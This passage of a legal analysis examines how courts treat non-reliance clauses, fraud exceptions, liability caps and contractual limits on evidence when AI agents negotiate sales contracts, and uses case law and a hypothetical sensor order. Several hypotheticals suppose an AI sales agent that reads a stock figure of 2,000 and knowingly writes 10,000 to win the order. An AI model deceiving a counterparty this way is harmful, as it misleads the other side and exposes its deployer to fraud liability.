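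The Feeneys also argued that public policy prevents anyone from disclaiming intentional fraud. Winston rejected this as a misreading of Delaware law, which lets parties disclaim reliance on statements made outside the contract, even ones the speaker knew were false, but not on false representations in the contract itself. Delaware judges disagree about whether an ordinary non-reliance clause also blocks a claim of fraudulent concealment, meaning an affirmative act to stop someone from discovering a fact. Winston did not decide that question because the Feeneys had alleged no such act.

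### A promise from one side only

Six months earlier, the Delaware Supreme Court had shown that enforcement depends heavily on who makes the promise. Johnson & Johnson bought Auris Health, a medical robotics company, for $3.4 billion and agreed to pay up to $2.35 billion more if Auris's products reached certain milestones. One milestone, worth $100 million, required regulatory clearance by the end of 2022 for an Auris device that destroys lung tissue. The procedure depended on a catheter that Johnson & Johnson already owned.

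On a call on January 24, 2019, Johnson & Johnson's chief executive, Alex Gorsky, told Auris that this milestone was so certain that his company saw it as an "effective up front payment". But a patient in a study of the catheter had died in December, and the US Food and Drug Administration had opened an inspection. Johnson & Johnson's deal team had heard about both events ten days before the call. Auris learned of them only after the sale closed.

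The trial court found fraud, and the Delaware Supreme Court upheld the finding. Gorsky's assurance counted as active concealment because it gave Auris no reason to ask about regulatory trouble. Johnson & Johnson argued that its internal analyses still put the milestone's chance of success at 85%. The judges answered that recklessness is enough for scienter, and that the deal team knew of the inspection and was already running a "sensitivity analysis" to see how the news affected the milestone's value.

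Johnson & Johnson's other defence was based on the contract. Its model non-reliance clause bound only Johnson & Johnson, so the company pointed instead to an exclusive remedy clause, which limited most claims after closing to a compensation procedure in the contract. The judges held that this clause could not substitute for a non-reliance promise from Auris. Bass, Berry & Sims' *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Extracontractual Fraud Claim in Earnout Dispute* observes that one-sided disclaimers are not uncommon in acquisition agreements and advises parties who want mutual protection to write disclaimers that bind both sides.

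Hoffman's part (c) begins with the words "Each party acknowledges", so the promise comes from whichever company might later claim to be the victim. It also expressly denies reliance, which section 3.10 did not do for Artera. Part (c) should therefore pass every Delaware test on form, but it is weak in what it covers.

### New York, Texas and England

New York reached a similar position decades before Delaware, but its courts look more closely at whether the disclaimer is specific. In *Danann Realty v. Harris* (1959), a company agreed to buy a building's lease and later claimed that the sellers had lied about operating expenses and profits. The contract stated that the sellers had made no representations about expenses, among other listed subjects, and that neither party was relying on any statement outside the document. New York's highest court dismissed the fraud claim because the buyer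 had disclaimed reliance on statements about the subject of the alleged lie. A general merger clause would not have barred the claim. Judge Stanley Fuld dissented, arguing that a person who obtains a contract by fraud should not be able to use a clause in that contract as a defense.

Later New York decisions recognise an exception for facts peculiarly within the seller's knowledge, though courts apply it less generously to sophisticated buyers who could have insisted on a warranty. The exception could matter a great deal in negotiations between agents, which often involve facts held only in one side's systems, such as stock levels and production schedules.

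Texas is stricter about wording. In *Italian Cowboy Partners v. Prudential* (2011), restaurant owners leased a building after the landlord's property manager assured them that it had no problems. The building smelled of sewer gas, and the manager had noticed the smell during an earlier tenancy. The lease included the tenant's acknowledgment that the landlord and its agents had made no representations other than those in the document. The Texas Supreme Court held that this was an ordinary merger clause and allowed the fraud claim. It distinguished between agreeing that nobody made other representations and agreeing not to rely on them. Winston enforced a clause of the first type in *Feeney*, so nearly the same sentence can defeat a fraud claim in Delaware but not in Texas.

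Texas courts do not automatically enforce even a clear disclaimer of reliance. They also consider whether the parties negotiated the term or took it from a standard form, whether they discussed the subject that later caused the dispute, whether the complaining party had a lawyer, whether the parties dealt at arm's length, and how much business experience they had. Part (c) uses the word "relied", so it would meet the clarity requirement that the landlord's clause failed. Given the other factors, it would be much more likely to be enforced in a standing supply agreement that both companies' lawyers had reviewed than in a contract for which two agents took it from a template overnight.

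English law goes further by requiring the clause to be reasonable. Under section 3 of the Misrepresentation Act 1967, a term that would exclude or restrict liability for misrepresentation has no effect unless it was reasonable when the parties made the contract, and the party relying on the term must prove that it was. Landlords and banks tried to avoid this test by arguing that a non-reliance clause excludes no liability, because none arises if the parties agree that nobody relied on a statement.

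In *First Tower Trustees v. CDS* (2018), the Court of Appeal held that a non-reliance clause in a lease excluded liability and therefore had to be reasonable. The landlord had told a prospective tenant of warehouse space that it knew of no environmental problems, then learned of asbestos and did not correct its answer. The tenant had acknowledged in the lease that it was not relying on anything the landlord said. The court reasoned that the landlord would have been liable without that clause. It agreed with the trial judge that the clause was unreasonable because it would have made the landlord's formal answers to the tenant's questions worthless.

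Under the English rule, a company can be liable for a false statement that induced a contract, even without fraud, unless it proves that it had reasonable grounds to believe the statement. A deployer whose agent invented a fact might struggle to prove this, because the agent's inputs would show that it had no basis for the claim. The reasonableness test for non-reliance clauses does not apply to many international sales of goods. Where it does apply, an English judge might well ask what purpose the two agents' questions and answers served if a clause required both companies to disregard them.

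### Why private traces fit the doctrine badly

All these cases concern something that one party communicated to the other. The Feeneys attended a presentation, Auris took part in a call, and the English tenant received written answers. A reasoning trace normally stays on the deployer's own systems. The other company does not see the trace before signing, and may never learn that it exists, so it cannot have relied on it. When both parties state in part (c) that they have not relied on such an account, the statement is usually already true and does not reduce what a plaintiff would have to prove.

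A party usually wants the other side's trace as evidence of something else. The trace may help to show what the agent had concluded about an ambiguous word, or that a false message was not an innocent mistake. Johnson & Johnson's sensitivity analysis was used this way in the *Fortis* case. The false representation was Gorsky's assurance, and the analysis was evidence of what his company knew when he gave it. Auris did not rely on the analysis, and nobody suggested that it had to. A non-reliance promise from Auris would have defeated the claim by preventing Auris from claiming reliance on the assurance, but it would not have addressed the analysis.

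The judge in *Prairie Capital* made the same distinction. A buyer with a non-reliance clause could not sue for fraud over statements outside the contract, but it could still use outside information, including other documents, to prove a fraud claim over a false statement inside the contract.

The "double liar" argument does not apply here either. A company that signs part (c) says that it has not relied on its opponent's trace, and that remains true if it later asks to see the trace. A court that refused to apply the clause would not be rewarding a false statement, so the main moral reason for enforcing non-reliance clauses is absent. The court would need another reason to exclude the trace, such as the cost of the dispute or doubts about whether traces are faithful.

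The non-reliance cases offer little support for reading part (c) as a promise not to use traces as evidence. A lawyer might argue for that reading because each party promises that it "will not rely" on an agent's account, and lawyers do speak of relying on a document in court. But in the non-reliance cases, courts treat reliance as a fact about why someone signed, and they hold a party to its own description of that fact. A promise about what a party will do in later litigation is closer to part (d), the restriction on evidence, and would need to satisfy the rules for agreements of that kind.

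Part (c) fits much better when an agent explains itself to the other side. Sales agents may give reasons for their offers, and one company might ask the other's agent months later what it meant by a term. These explanations are communications that a person or agent could act on, and they may be plausible inventions. A promise not to rely on them would, for example, stop a buyer from claiming that it continued with a bad contract because the supplier's agent had given a reassuring explanation of a price clause.

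Exception (e)(i) narrows that protection by lifting part (c) when a party offers agent records to prove fraud. Sellers of companies want non-reliance clauses mainly to defeat fraud claims based on statements outside the contract, and the exception largely removes that use from Hoffman's clause. The clause still covers claims that do not require dishonesty, such as negligent misrepresentation, in which the speaker was merely careless. This is a defensible choice for a clause about unreliable software, but it means the Delaware decisions that enforced disclaimers against alleged deliberate lies support Hoffman's clause less than they seem to.

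Reasoning records can also be evidence of whether a buyer relied on a false statement, though no case has yet addressed this use. If the buyer's agent accepted a deal and no employee read the messages, the buyer must show that the statement influenced its software. The agent's trace might contain a sentence such as "the seller has stock, so this offer is safer than the others". The seller could respond that the trace may not reflect why the agent accepted. The buyer could then rerun the agent without the false message to see whether it still accepted. A reliable test would need many runs, and a judge would have to decide how large a difference in acceptance rates amounts to reliance.

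### A false message about the sensors

Suppose the contract for 10,000 sensors this time clearly allows delivery until 31 October, so the supplier breaks no promise by delivering on the 30th. The buyer's agent had a rival offer with an earlier date, but it asked this supplier's agent about availability and chose the supplier because of the answer. The supplier's agent had replied in the chat that all 10,000 sensors were in the warehouse and ready to ship, although the supplier's stock database had just returned a figure of 2,000. The buyer again loses $60,000 in idle production, and its best claim is now fraud.

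If the contract has only an integration clause, the claim can go ahead in Delaware, New York or Texas. The supplier may argue that the buyer could not justifiably expect early delivery after signing a contract that set delivery for the end of October. The buyer would reply that it relied on a statement about existing stock, which was false regardless of the delivery date.

Hoffman's clause should produce the same result. Part (c) covers only accounts of an agent's reasons for the terms, and the message about the warehouse is a statement of fact about goods. The supplier's trace is then available under the fraud exception, and it may show that the agent read the figure 2,000 and wrote 10,000 anyway. The database query record is probably better evidence because it shows what information the agent received without relying on the agent's account of its thinking. Whether the agent's knowledge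 counts as the supplier's would remain unsettled.

The result is less certain if the supplier's agent instead writes, "We can offer $40 because all 10,000 sensors are already in our warehouse." The false statement now helps explain why the agent proposed a price, so part (c), read literally, covers it. The buyer would turn to the fraud exception, which refers to prompts, configurations, traces, logs and model internals but does not mention messages between the parties. The buyer could argue that a stored chat is a log. If the agent had misread the database, and nobody was dishonest or reckless, the exception would not apply, and the buyer might lose a claim for negligent misrepresentation because the agent gave the stock figure as a reason for its price. A drafter could prevent this by stating that part (c) does not affect statements about goods, prices, stock or other facts outside the agent's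 reasoning.

A supplier that wanted real protection would ask for a different clause, in which the buyer states that the supplier and its agents made no representations about stock or availability except in the signed order, and that the buyer relied on none. In Delaware this would probably defeat the fraud claim, even if the trace showed a deliberate lie. The judge would dismiss the case on the contract's wording and might never see the trace. In New York the specific reference to stock would help the supplier, but the buyer could argue that only the supplier could have known what stock it held. In Texas the express words about reliance would help, though a judge would still ask how the parties came to agree on them. An English judge would not let the supplier exclude liability for its own fraud. If the falsehood was only careless, the judge would ask whether the clause was reasonable, provided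 the reasonableness test applied to the sale.

The simplest way for the buyer to protect itself is to get the statement into the contract. Its agent could refuse to accept until the signed order included a sentence in which the supplier represents that it has 10,000 sensors in stock. A bare line reading "availability: 10,000" would be riskier. The Feeneys' contract also contained the number they cared about, but the judge decided that it was not a promise about value.

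## Where does fraud override the contract?

A non-reliance promise gives a supplier no defence when the lie is in the contract itself. Delaware judges call this contractual fraud. It occurs when one party knowingly makes a false statement in the contract and the other side relies on it and suffers a loss. Courts let companies limit their liability for honest mistakes in a contract, but not for deliberate lies. Exception (e)(i) of Hoffman's clause, which lets a party use agents' records to prove fraud, partly reflects this rule.

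### A $500 million sale with a $20 million cap

In *Abry Partners V, L.P. v. F & W Acquisition LLC*, Strine (2006) had to decide how far a seller could limit its liability for false statements in a contract. Providence, a private equity firm, sold a magazine and book publisher to ABRY, another private equity firm, for $500 million. ABRY had offered about ten times the publisher's yearly earnings, so each extra dollar of reported earnings could add ten dollars to the price. ABRY alleged that Providence and the publisher's managers had inflated the accounts, for example by cutting the reserve for returned books by $500,000 and lengthening a British subsidiary's quarter by a week to capture more revenue.

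The contract limited ABRY's compensation for any false statement in it to $20 million, or 4% of the price, and barred ABRY from undoing the sale. Providence argued that two sophisticated firms had negotiated this limit and set the price with it in mind.

Strine agreed that the parties could divide the risk of error however they liked, because negotiators understand their own deal better than a judge does, as long as the speaker "did not consciously convey an untruth". But a seller that lies about a fact in the contract cannot hold the buyer to a cap. He relied on the general view that lying is wrong, and found no sound economic reason to protect a seller that had lied to get the deal. Protecting such sellers would also make contractual promises less reliable.

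To escape the cap, ABRY had to prove either that Providence had lied in the contract or that Providence knew the publisher's statements in it were false. If only the publisher's managers knew, the cap would stand. If a company's AI agent writes a false statement into an order, a court could similarly ask whether the company itself knew the statement was false.

Strine's rule is easy to defend when people write the contract, because an honest seller loses nothing by accepting liability for its own lies. An honest company that uses an AI agent may still worry that the agent will state something false. The rule allows the company to limit that risk by contract, as long as the law does not treat the agent's false statement as the company's own conscious lie.

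### Blocking the claim by other means

In *Online HealthNow, Inc. v. CIP OCL Investments, LLC*, Slights (2021) extended the rule to terms that restrict when and whom a buyer can sue. The media company Bertelsmann had agreed to buy a provider of online professional courses for a base price of $525 million. The contract stated that the provider's tax returns were correct in all material respects. According to the complaint, the provider had set up its tax software for only about 400 of its roughly 9,000 products, and had paid about $168,000 in sales and use taxes on more than $300 million of revenue. The sellers allegedly told another bidder about the problem but not Bertelsmann. That bidder estimated the liability at $8 million to $9 million.

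Under a survival clause, every statement in the contract lost its legal effect when the sale closed. A non-recourse clause allowed claims only against the companies that were parties to the contract, which protected individual executives and the fund behind the seller. If a court had enforced both clauses, Bertelsmann would have had no claim against anyone once it paid. Slights refused to dismiss the case, because a party that knowingly uses a contract to commit fraud cannot use the same contract to defeat the fraud claim.

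An exclusion clause restricts the evidence a party can use to prove its claim. No court has decided whether the reasoning in *Online HealthNow* applies to such a restriction. It probably would if the clause had no fraud exception and the excluded records were central to the case, because the seller would again be using its own dishonest contract to protect itself. The argument would be weaker if the buyer could prove the fraud in other ways, because the clause would then make the claim harder to prove but not impossible. Hoffman's exception (e)(i) largely avoids this problem, and it goes further than Delaware law requires because it also covers lies told outside the contract.

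### What the word "fraud" covers

In Delaware, fraud ordinarily includes reckless indifference to the truth, but parties can agree on a narrower definition. In *Express Scripts v. Bracket Holdings* (2021), a buyer had agreed to claim on an insurance policy for false statements in the contract, except in cases of "deliberate fraud". A jury awarded the buyer more than $82 million after the trial judge said recklessness was enough. The Delaware Supreme Court overturned the verdict because the word "deliberate" excluded recklessness.

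The same adjective in an exclusion clause could remove the claims that AI agents are most likely to cause. A company will seldom intend its agent to invent a stock figure, but it may keep using the agent knowing that it sometimes does, which is closer to recklessness than to a deliberate lie.

Hoffman's exception does not define "fraud", and it lists "intentional misrepresentation" separately. A buyer could argue that "fraud" must include recklessness, because Delaware judges avoid readings that make a word redundant. A supplier could cite a footnote in *Fortis Advisors, LLC v. Krafton, Inc*, where Will (2026) explains that courts presume "fraud" in a contract has its common-law meaning and describes that meaning as an "intentional perversion of truth". The drafter could avoid the dispute by mentioning recklessness.

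Delaware judges also disagree about when a contract bars a fraud claim against a party that hid a fact without stating anything false. In *TransDigm v. Alcoa* (2013), the seller of a business allegedly concealed that a key customer planned to buy much less. The buyer had promised not to rely on statements outside the contract, but had made no such promise about the completeness of the information it received, so the judge allowed a claim for active concealment. Two years later, the judge in *Prairie Capital* rejected this distinction.

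Suppose a sales manager instructs an agent to steer every conversation away from stock levels. If the buyer has signed an ordinary non-reliance clause, it might have a claim under *TransDigm* but probably not under *Prairie Capital*. The agent's prompt would be the best evidence of the instruction. Hoffman's exception also mentions concealment, but only the deliberate concealment of a record, so the buyer would have to persuade the court that hiding a fact about the goods was itself fraud.

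### California and England

California law is stricter about these limits. Section 1668 of its Civil Code invalidates contracts that aim, "directly or indirectly", to exempt anyone from responsibility for their own fraud. The section does not distinguish between lies inside and outside the contract. The word "indirectly" would help a party attack an exclusion clause that had no fraud exception, because excluding the best evidence of fraud may have the same effect as a promise not to sue. It is uncertain how a California court would respond, but the court might first ask whether the remaining evidence was enough to prove the claim.

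The leading English case, *HIH Casualty v. Chase Manhattan Bank* (2003), distinguished a party's own fraud from fraud by its agent. Chase had lent money to film producers and insured itself against poor returns. The insurers alleged that Chase's broker had lied to them, and Chase relied on policy terms that reduced its responsibility for what others told the insurers. The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, confirmed that a party cannot exclude liability for its own fraud in obtaining a contract. It left open whether a party could exclude liability for its agent's fraud, but held that any such exclusion would require clear and unmistakable words, which the policy did not contain.

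A company could try to use this opening by arguing that a lie by its AI agent was not the company's. It would need a clause that expressly excused the agent's fraud. As Lord Bingham recognised in *HIH*, asking for such a term is likely to alarm the other side. The company would also have to explain how software can commit fraud.

### $34 billion or $5.2 billion

*In re SwervePay Acquisition, LLC* (McCormick, 2026) shows how much a fraud case can depend on what the people behind a false statement wrote to each other. SwervePay processed card payments for other businesses and kept a share of each payment. In February 2020, investors led by the private equity firm New Mountain bought it to add to Ontario, a software company they already owned. SwervePay's owners received $9.9 million in cash and some equity. They would receive much more if SwervePay earned enough revenue from payments by Ontario's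 customers, so they wanted to know how large those payments were.

The investors' figure of $34 billion a year came from industry averages, not from Ontario's own transactions. In December 2019, John Durrett, an analyst working for the investors, used a month of real data from Ontario's four main payment vendors to estimate the annual total at just over $5.2 billion. By January the investors were using about $5 billion in their own planning.

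SwervePay's chief executive, Jaeme Adams, believed that Ontario's customers made $40 billion to $50 billion of payments that Ontario was not yet earning money from, and asked for a breakdown. On February 6 Durrett proposed sending Adams a summary of his estimate. Michael Oshinsky, a vice president at New Mountain, agreed, then decided to let the sellers make their own assumptions. If their number was too low, he wrote, "we'll steer them up". Two days later he asked colleagues whether there was "any intellectually honest way to show the $34B". Shortly before midnight Oshinsky sent Adams the $34 billion calculation without any warning about how it had been made. The next morning another investor, Robert Wechsler, told the group that what Adams had received was "meaningless".

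McCormick found that the investors knew the figure was false. The contract contained no non-reliance promise to protect the investors, and the sellers had reasonably relied on the only people who had the data. McCormick calculated damages as if the $34 billion had been real. They came to about $120.1 million before interest: $43,750,000 for a missed cash payment, $75,692,297 for missed equity and $656,923 for the lower value of equity the sellers already held. Grosack (2026) writes in *No Swerving from Fraud* that the result rested "almost entirely on the acquiror's own internal communications".

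### If agents had prepared the figures

If AI agents had done all the investors' work on this deal and the company had kept no reasoning traces or internal messages, the sellers could still have proved most of their case. Adams's request and the reply would have shown that the $34 billion answer was false, and the minutes of SwervePay's board would have shown that its directors relied on it. Durrett's spreadsheet would have shown that the investors' systems contained a much lower estimate when the message went out.

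The spreadsheet would also be some evidence of scienter, because holding one figure and sending another more than six times as large calls for an explanation. But the investors could plausibly have said that they had two estimates and that their agent chose the one based on the whole market. Durrett had warned colleagues that the vendor data was limited, and another team member suspected that one vendor was hiding revenue.

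Oshinsky testified similarly at trial that he had held back Durrett's analysis because he did not want to send inaccurate information. He also said he had warned Adams by phone about the $34 billion figure. McCormick rejected both accounts because they did not fit the emails from the time. Without those emails, the judge would have had to decide mainly on the spreadsheet and the witnesses' credibility. The sellers might still have won, since they only had to show that fraud was more likely than not, and recklessness would have been enough. If the contract had required proof of "deliberate fraud", they could easily have lost.

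Reasoning traces could have filled some of the gap if the company had kept them, but they would not have been equivalent to the emails. Lawyers could question the people who wrote the emails, and those people reached a joint decision partly through them. A trace may omit what drove the agent's choice. Messages between several agents working on a deal would be closer to emails, because one agent acts on what another has told it.

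### A chatbot's advice as evidence

In the *Krafton* case, the chief executive's conversations with a chatbot became evidence of the company's motives. Krafton, a South Korean games company, bought the studio behind the underwater game *Subnautica* in 2021 for $500 million and promised up to $250 million more if sales were high enough. The contract gave operational control to the studio's chief executive and two founders, and Krafton could dismiss them only for cause. In 2025 Krafton forecast that the planned release of a sequel would trigger a payment of about $191.8 million.

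Krafton's chief executive, Changhan Kim, asked ChatGPT for help. It replied that the payment would be hard to cancel, and later produced a strategy in case the two sides failed to agree. One recommendation was to lock down the right to publish the game on Steam, the main online store for PC games. Krafton did this, followed most of the other recommendations, and dismissed all three executives in July. It first claimed they wanted to release the game too early. During the lawsuit it argued instead that they had hidden changes in their roles and had wrongly downloaded company data.

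Will found that neither of the later grounds met the contract's definition of cause. The chatbot conversations helped explain why Krafton was looking for a way to remove the executives, but they did not decide whether it had cause. The judge reinstated the studio's chief executive and extended the period for earning the extra payment, leaving any damages for a later stage. Sidley's *Earnouts, AI, and Equitable Remedies* warns that the other side may obtain executives' prompts in discovery, and that the prompts may not be privileged if the executives are not seeking a lawyer's advice.

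The chatbot's text was useful evidence whether or not it reflected how the model had reached its advice, because Kim's requests showed what he wanted and the answers showed what he had been told before he acted. An agent's trace is harder to use when no person read it, because a court must decide whether it reveals anything about the company's knowledge or purpose.

Hoffman's clause would probably not have kept these conversations out, since the sellers used them to show Krafton's motive, not to interpret the contract. A broader clause could have, such as one excluding AI records for every purpose except proving fraud. Under that clause, a plaintiff in a case like *Krafton* could not use the records, because its claim would be for breach of contract, and a dishonest reason for ending a contract is not necessarily fraud.

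### Getting far enough to see the record

The fraud exception is weaker in practice because a party may need the other side's records to make the claim that would give it access to them. In Delaware and federal courts, a plaintiff must describe an alleged fraud in detail in its complaint, before discovery begins. It must normally identify the false statement, who made it and when. It can allege in general terms that the defendant knew the truth, but it must give some reason to think the truth was knowable and the defendant was in a position to know it.

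This is easier when the false statement is in the contract, as the judge in *Prairie Capital* observed, because the document shows who stated what and when. The plaintiff still needs facts suggesting that the statement was false. In the large Delaware cases, the plaintiffs often had unusual access to such facts. ABRY found the alleged accounting problems after it took over the publisher. Bertelsmann owned the company by the time it sued, and its complaint described an internal email about the tax problem. Adams went to work for Ontario after the sale. In March 2021 he searched old emails, found a link to Durrett's spreadsheet, and worked out from its edit history that the investors had known about the lower estimate before the deal closed. SwervePay's former owners sued two months later.

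A company that buys sensors has its own agent's messages and whatever it can learn from the goods, but not the supplier's internal emails. This may be enough to detect a lie about stock, but a lie about the other side's private limits is much harder to detect. If a buyer's agent claims that it cannot pay more than $38, the seller can quote the message exactly and still have no reason to think it was false. The seller would need the buyer's prompt to find out, but may never learn enough to allege fraud and request the prompt.

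A plaintiff with a warranty can instead start with a claim for breach of warranty, which does not require proof of anyone's state of mind and is not subject to the special rule about detail in fraud claims. The plaintiff can then obtain ordinary business records in discovery and, if they reveal a lie, ask the court for permission to add a fraud claim. Hoffman's clause should not prevent this, because it does not list stock records among the excluded materials. But a seller misled by a false budget ceiling usually has no warranty about the ceiling, so it cannot start this way.

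Even a plaintiff that gets past this stage may find that no trace exists. People tend to leave copies of what they know in other people's inboxes. Kim admitted deleting relevant ChatGPT logs, including the conversation about cancelling the payment, but the chatbot's answer survived because he had complained about it to a colleague on Slack. In the SwervePay case, three people on the investors' side deleted text messages after being told to preserve them, but the emails still proved the fraud. An agent's trace may exist only on its deployer's servers, so if the deployer deletes it, there may be no other copy, even if a court later penalises the deletion.

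### Whose knowledge counts

In the SwervePay case, McCormick attributed Oshinsky's knowledge to New Mountain over the investors' objection, because Oshinsky worked for the firm and was doing his job when he sent the message. The law attributes to an employer what an employee learns and does within the scope of the employee's authority.

It is unclear whether this rule applies to software. Suppose an AI sales agent reads a stock figure of 2,000 and writes 10,000 in an order. One argument for attributing the agent's knowledge to the company is that the company would have been responsible if a human salesperson had done the same, and it should not be able to avoid a fraud claim by automating the job. The argument against is that fraud is a form of dishonesty, and it is uncertain whether a language model knows or intends anything in the relevant sense. DeMott's view that an AI agent is legally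 a tool also weighs against attribution, since the law does not ordinarily attribute a tool's knowledge to its user.

If the software's knowledge does not count, the court must look at the people in the company, and none of them may have known all the relevant facts. The warehouse manager knows there are 2,000 sensors but has never heard of the order, while the sales director knows the agent is taking orders but has not checked the stock. English law does not combine two innocent people's knowledge to establish fraud. In *Armstrong v. Strain* (1952), an estate agent innocently gave a buyer a misleading account of a house that its owner knew had structural problems. The owner was not liable for fraud, because he had not known the agent would make the statement and the agent had not known it was false. American courts have disagreed about when they can combine different employees' knowledge.

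The court could instead ask whether the company was reckless in how it used the agent. Relevant evidence would include test results, earlier complaints, and the developer's warnings that the agent sometimes invented figures. This test would resemble the Singapore court's focus in *Quoine* on what the programmer knew, but it would also cover what the company learned while the agent was running. Courts will probably prefer this approach because it lets them avoid deciding what software knows.

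In Delaware, recklessness may not be enough to remove a cap on damages. Strine protected buyers against conscious lies but let the parties limit liability for other false statements. A carefully written cap could therefore survive if the company was reckless but nobody there knew that the agent's statement was false. A plaintiff would then have a strong reason to argue that the agent's knowledge should be attributed to the company.

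### A warranty about the sensors

Suppose the false stock claim from the sales chat is now in the signed order, where the supplier "represents and warrants" that it has 10,000 sensors in stock and ready to ship. Its database again shows 2,000. The buyer can prove that it chose this supplier because of the warranty and lost $60,000 as a result. But the contract limits damages for any false statement to $16,000, or 4% of the $400,000 price, the same proportion as in the ABRY sale.

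The buyer should be able to recover the $16,000 without proving what anyone knew. The stock database would show that the warranty was false. The words "represents and warrants" also avoid the problem in the Feeney case, where Winston found no representation about value in the contract. To recover the other $44,000, the buyer must prove fraud.

The buyer may be able to make that claim without seeing the supplier's files. If most of the sensors carry manufacturing dates later than the August order, the buyer has good evidence that those sensors were not in stock when the supplier signed. A supplier is in a position to know what is in its own warehouse. The complaint should therefore survive a motion to dismiss, and exception (e)(i) would then let the buyer use the agent's trace to prove the fraud.

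What the buyer recovers would depend on what the records show:

- If a sales manager saw the figure of 2,000 and approved the order anyway, the supplier lied, and the buyer should recover the full $60,000.
- If the trace shows that the agent confused two product codes and reported the stock of a different sensor, and nobody at the supplier noticed, the statement was a mistake. The limit applies and the buyer recovers $16,000.
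- If the trace shows that the agent read the correct figure and wrote 10,000 to win the order, but no person knew, the result depends on attribution. The buyer recovers $60,000 if the agent's knowledge counts as the supplier's. Otherwise it probably recovers $16,000, even if the supplier was reckless in using the agent.

If the supplier kept no trace, the buyer might have only a database record showing that the agent received the figure 2,000 a minute before it wrote 10,000 in the order. A judge could infer that the agent ignored the correct figure. But unless the supplier had logged every query, the record would also be consistent with the agent looking up the wrong product code afterward. The buyer has to prove that fraud is more likely than not, so it would recover only $16,000 if the two explanations seemed equally likely.

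## Can parties agree in advance what evidence a court may see?

Suppose the sensor buyer and its supplier go to court over the meaning of "by the end of the quarter", and nobody alleges a lie. The non-reliance promise in part (c) is of little relevance here, because one company only wants the judge to read the other's trace. Part (d) addresses this request. It is an evidence agreement, a contract term that fixes what the parties may use as proof in a later dispute. Courts test these agreements differently from promises about reliance.

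In Hoffman's clause, the parties promise not to demand each other's prompts and traces when the contract's meaning is in dispute, and not to offer them to the court. They also promise to treat the signed order as conclusive and, under the fallback in part (f), to give the material no weight if a judge admits it anyway.

The promises not to demand or offer traces concern the companies' own conduct. American judges mostly leave the parties to gather and present the evidence, so if both companies keep these promises, the judge has nothing to enforce and will probably never see a trace. The promises about conclusive evidence and weight concern how the judge should reason, so they work only if the judge cooperates. Part (d) also states that the material is not "admissible", which is for the judge to decide. The judge is not a party to the contract and cannot be sued for ignoring it.

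Damages, the usual remedy for breach of contract, would work badly against a company that breaks its promise and demands the traces. If the other company lost its case because of a trace, it could sue for breach and claim the amount of the judgment as its loss, which would undo the result of the first lawsuit. The only useful remedy is for the judge to refuse the demand or exclude the trace.

Even if part (d) were fully enforceable, a judge could still see a reasoning trace under the authority exception. Judges often have to consider evidence for one purpose and ignore it for another, and they instruct juries to do the same. Exception (e)(v), which covers discovery orders that the judge declines to limit, could also let traces into court. It protects a company from breaching its contract by obeying such an order, but the company's opponent could argue that the material is then available for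 every purpose. The more natural reading is that the exception covers handing the material over but not its later use at trial, and a drafter could easily make that explicit.

### The argument from waiver

The law professor Henry Noyes argues in *If You (Re)Build It, They Will Come* (2007) that courts should enforce agreements in which parties give up in advance anything they could give up during a lawsuit or by choosing arbitration, unless Congress has forbidden it. Most rules of American litigation apply only if somebody invokes them. A party may decide not to request documents, for example, or may let improper evidence in by failing to object. The promises not to demand and not to offer traces pass Noyes's test easily, since no litigant has to do either.

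Courts have enforced much more drastic waivers than an agreement to exclude evidence. In *D. H. Overmyer v. Frick* (1972), the US Supreme Court upheld an agreement that let a creditor obtain a judgment against a corporate debtor without notice or a hearing. The debtor had lawyers and received something in return. On this argument, a company that can waive its right to defend itself should also be able to waive access to an AI agent's reasoning records.

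The leading decision on agreements about evidence is *United States v. Mezzanatto* (1995), a criminal case. After his arrest on a drug charge, Gary Mezzanatto wanted to negotiate with prosecutors. Federal rules normally keep a defendant's statements in such talks out of the trial. The prosecutor would meet him only if he agreed that the prosecution could use his statements to contradict him if he testified differently. He did, the prosecutor confronted him with his earlier statements, and the jury convicted him. The Supreme Court upheld the waiver, reasoning that parties can presumptively waive the rules of evidence by voluntary agreement. Noyes thinks this reasoning applies at least as strongly to civil cases, because courts should protect people accused of crimes more than companies in a contract dispute.

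But the opinion also contains the best argument against part (d). The justices said that some evidence rules may be "so fundamental to the reliability of the factfinding process" that nobody can waive them. Their example, taken from an earlier case, was a defendant who agrees to a trial by twelve orangutans. They accepted Mezzanatto's waiver partly because it gave the jury more information. They added, quoting a 1933 note in the *Harvard Law Review*, that a contract to deprive a court of relevant testimony "stands on a different ground". Part (d) is a contract of that kind. Noyes, who favours enforcement, concedes that courts will look closely at new exclusions that parties invent.

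Noyes replies that American civil courts have never put finding the truth above everything else. Plaintiffs can drop their claims, and both sides can settle without anyone learning what happened. The ordinary standard of proof requires only that a fact be more likely than not, which Noyes calls the smallest possible step up from a coin flip. He argues that if the legal system gives up some accuracy for speed and lower cost, companies should be free to do the same. He accepts that a court would refuse to decide a case by an actual coin flip.

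Part (d) differs somewhat from a settlement. When parties settle, or a debtor agrees to judgment in advance, the court makes no finding. Under part (d), a judge would hear the dispute and announce what the contract means without seeing a possibly important document. Whether this should trouble the judge depends on what is missing. Excluding the traces made no difference in the first version of the sensor dispute. In the second, where the buyer's agent had worked out what the supplier meant, it could move $60,000 from one company to the other. A judge may be unable to tell which kind of case it is without reading the traces.

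Lawyers defending part (d) can draw on a precedent older than *Mezzanatto*. The parol evidence rule already limits the use of earlier negotiations, and parties have long tried to extend it. A lease in a 1963 New Jersey appeals court case stated that none of the earlier negotiations "shall be used to interpret or construe this lease". Part (d) applies the same idea to software. A judge who sees it as a long integration clause will find it less alarming than one who sees it as a private rule of evidence. But judges differ on how readily they look outside a document to resolve an ambiguity, and those who usually do so may be reluctant to let the parties forbid it.

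### What judges may want to protect

Some state courts have rejected private evidence rules outright. *Bespoke Discovery* (Erickson, 2018) cites a 1933 Indiana decision that courts should make the rules of evidence for all cases, for the sake of uniformity, and a 2000 Kansas decision that parties may not devise their own. Two decisions 67 years apart are weak evidence of a trend, but they show that *Mezzanatto*, which interpreted federal rules, does not settle the question for a contract dispute in a state court.

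Judges also have powers that no contract can remove. They can punish misconduct in a lawsuit, and federal judges can call and question witnesses on their own initiative. If a judge suspected that a company was using part (d) to hide a forged order, the judge could investigate regardless of what the parties had promised each other.

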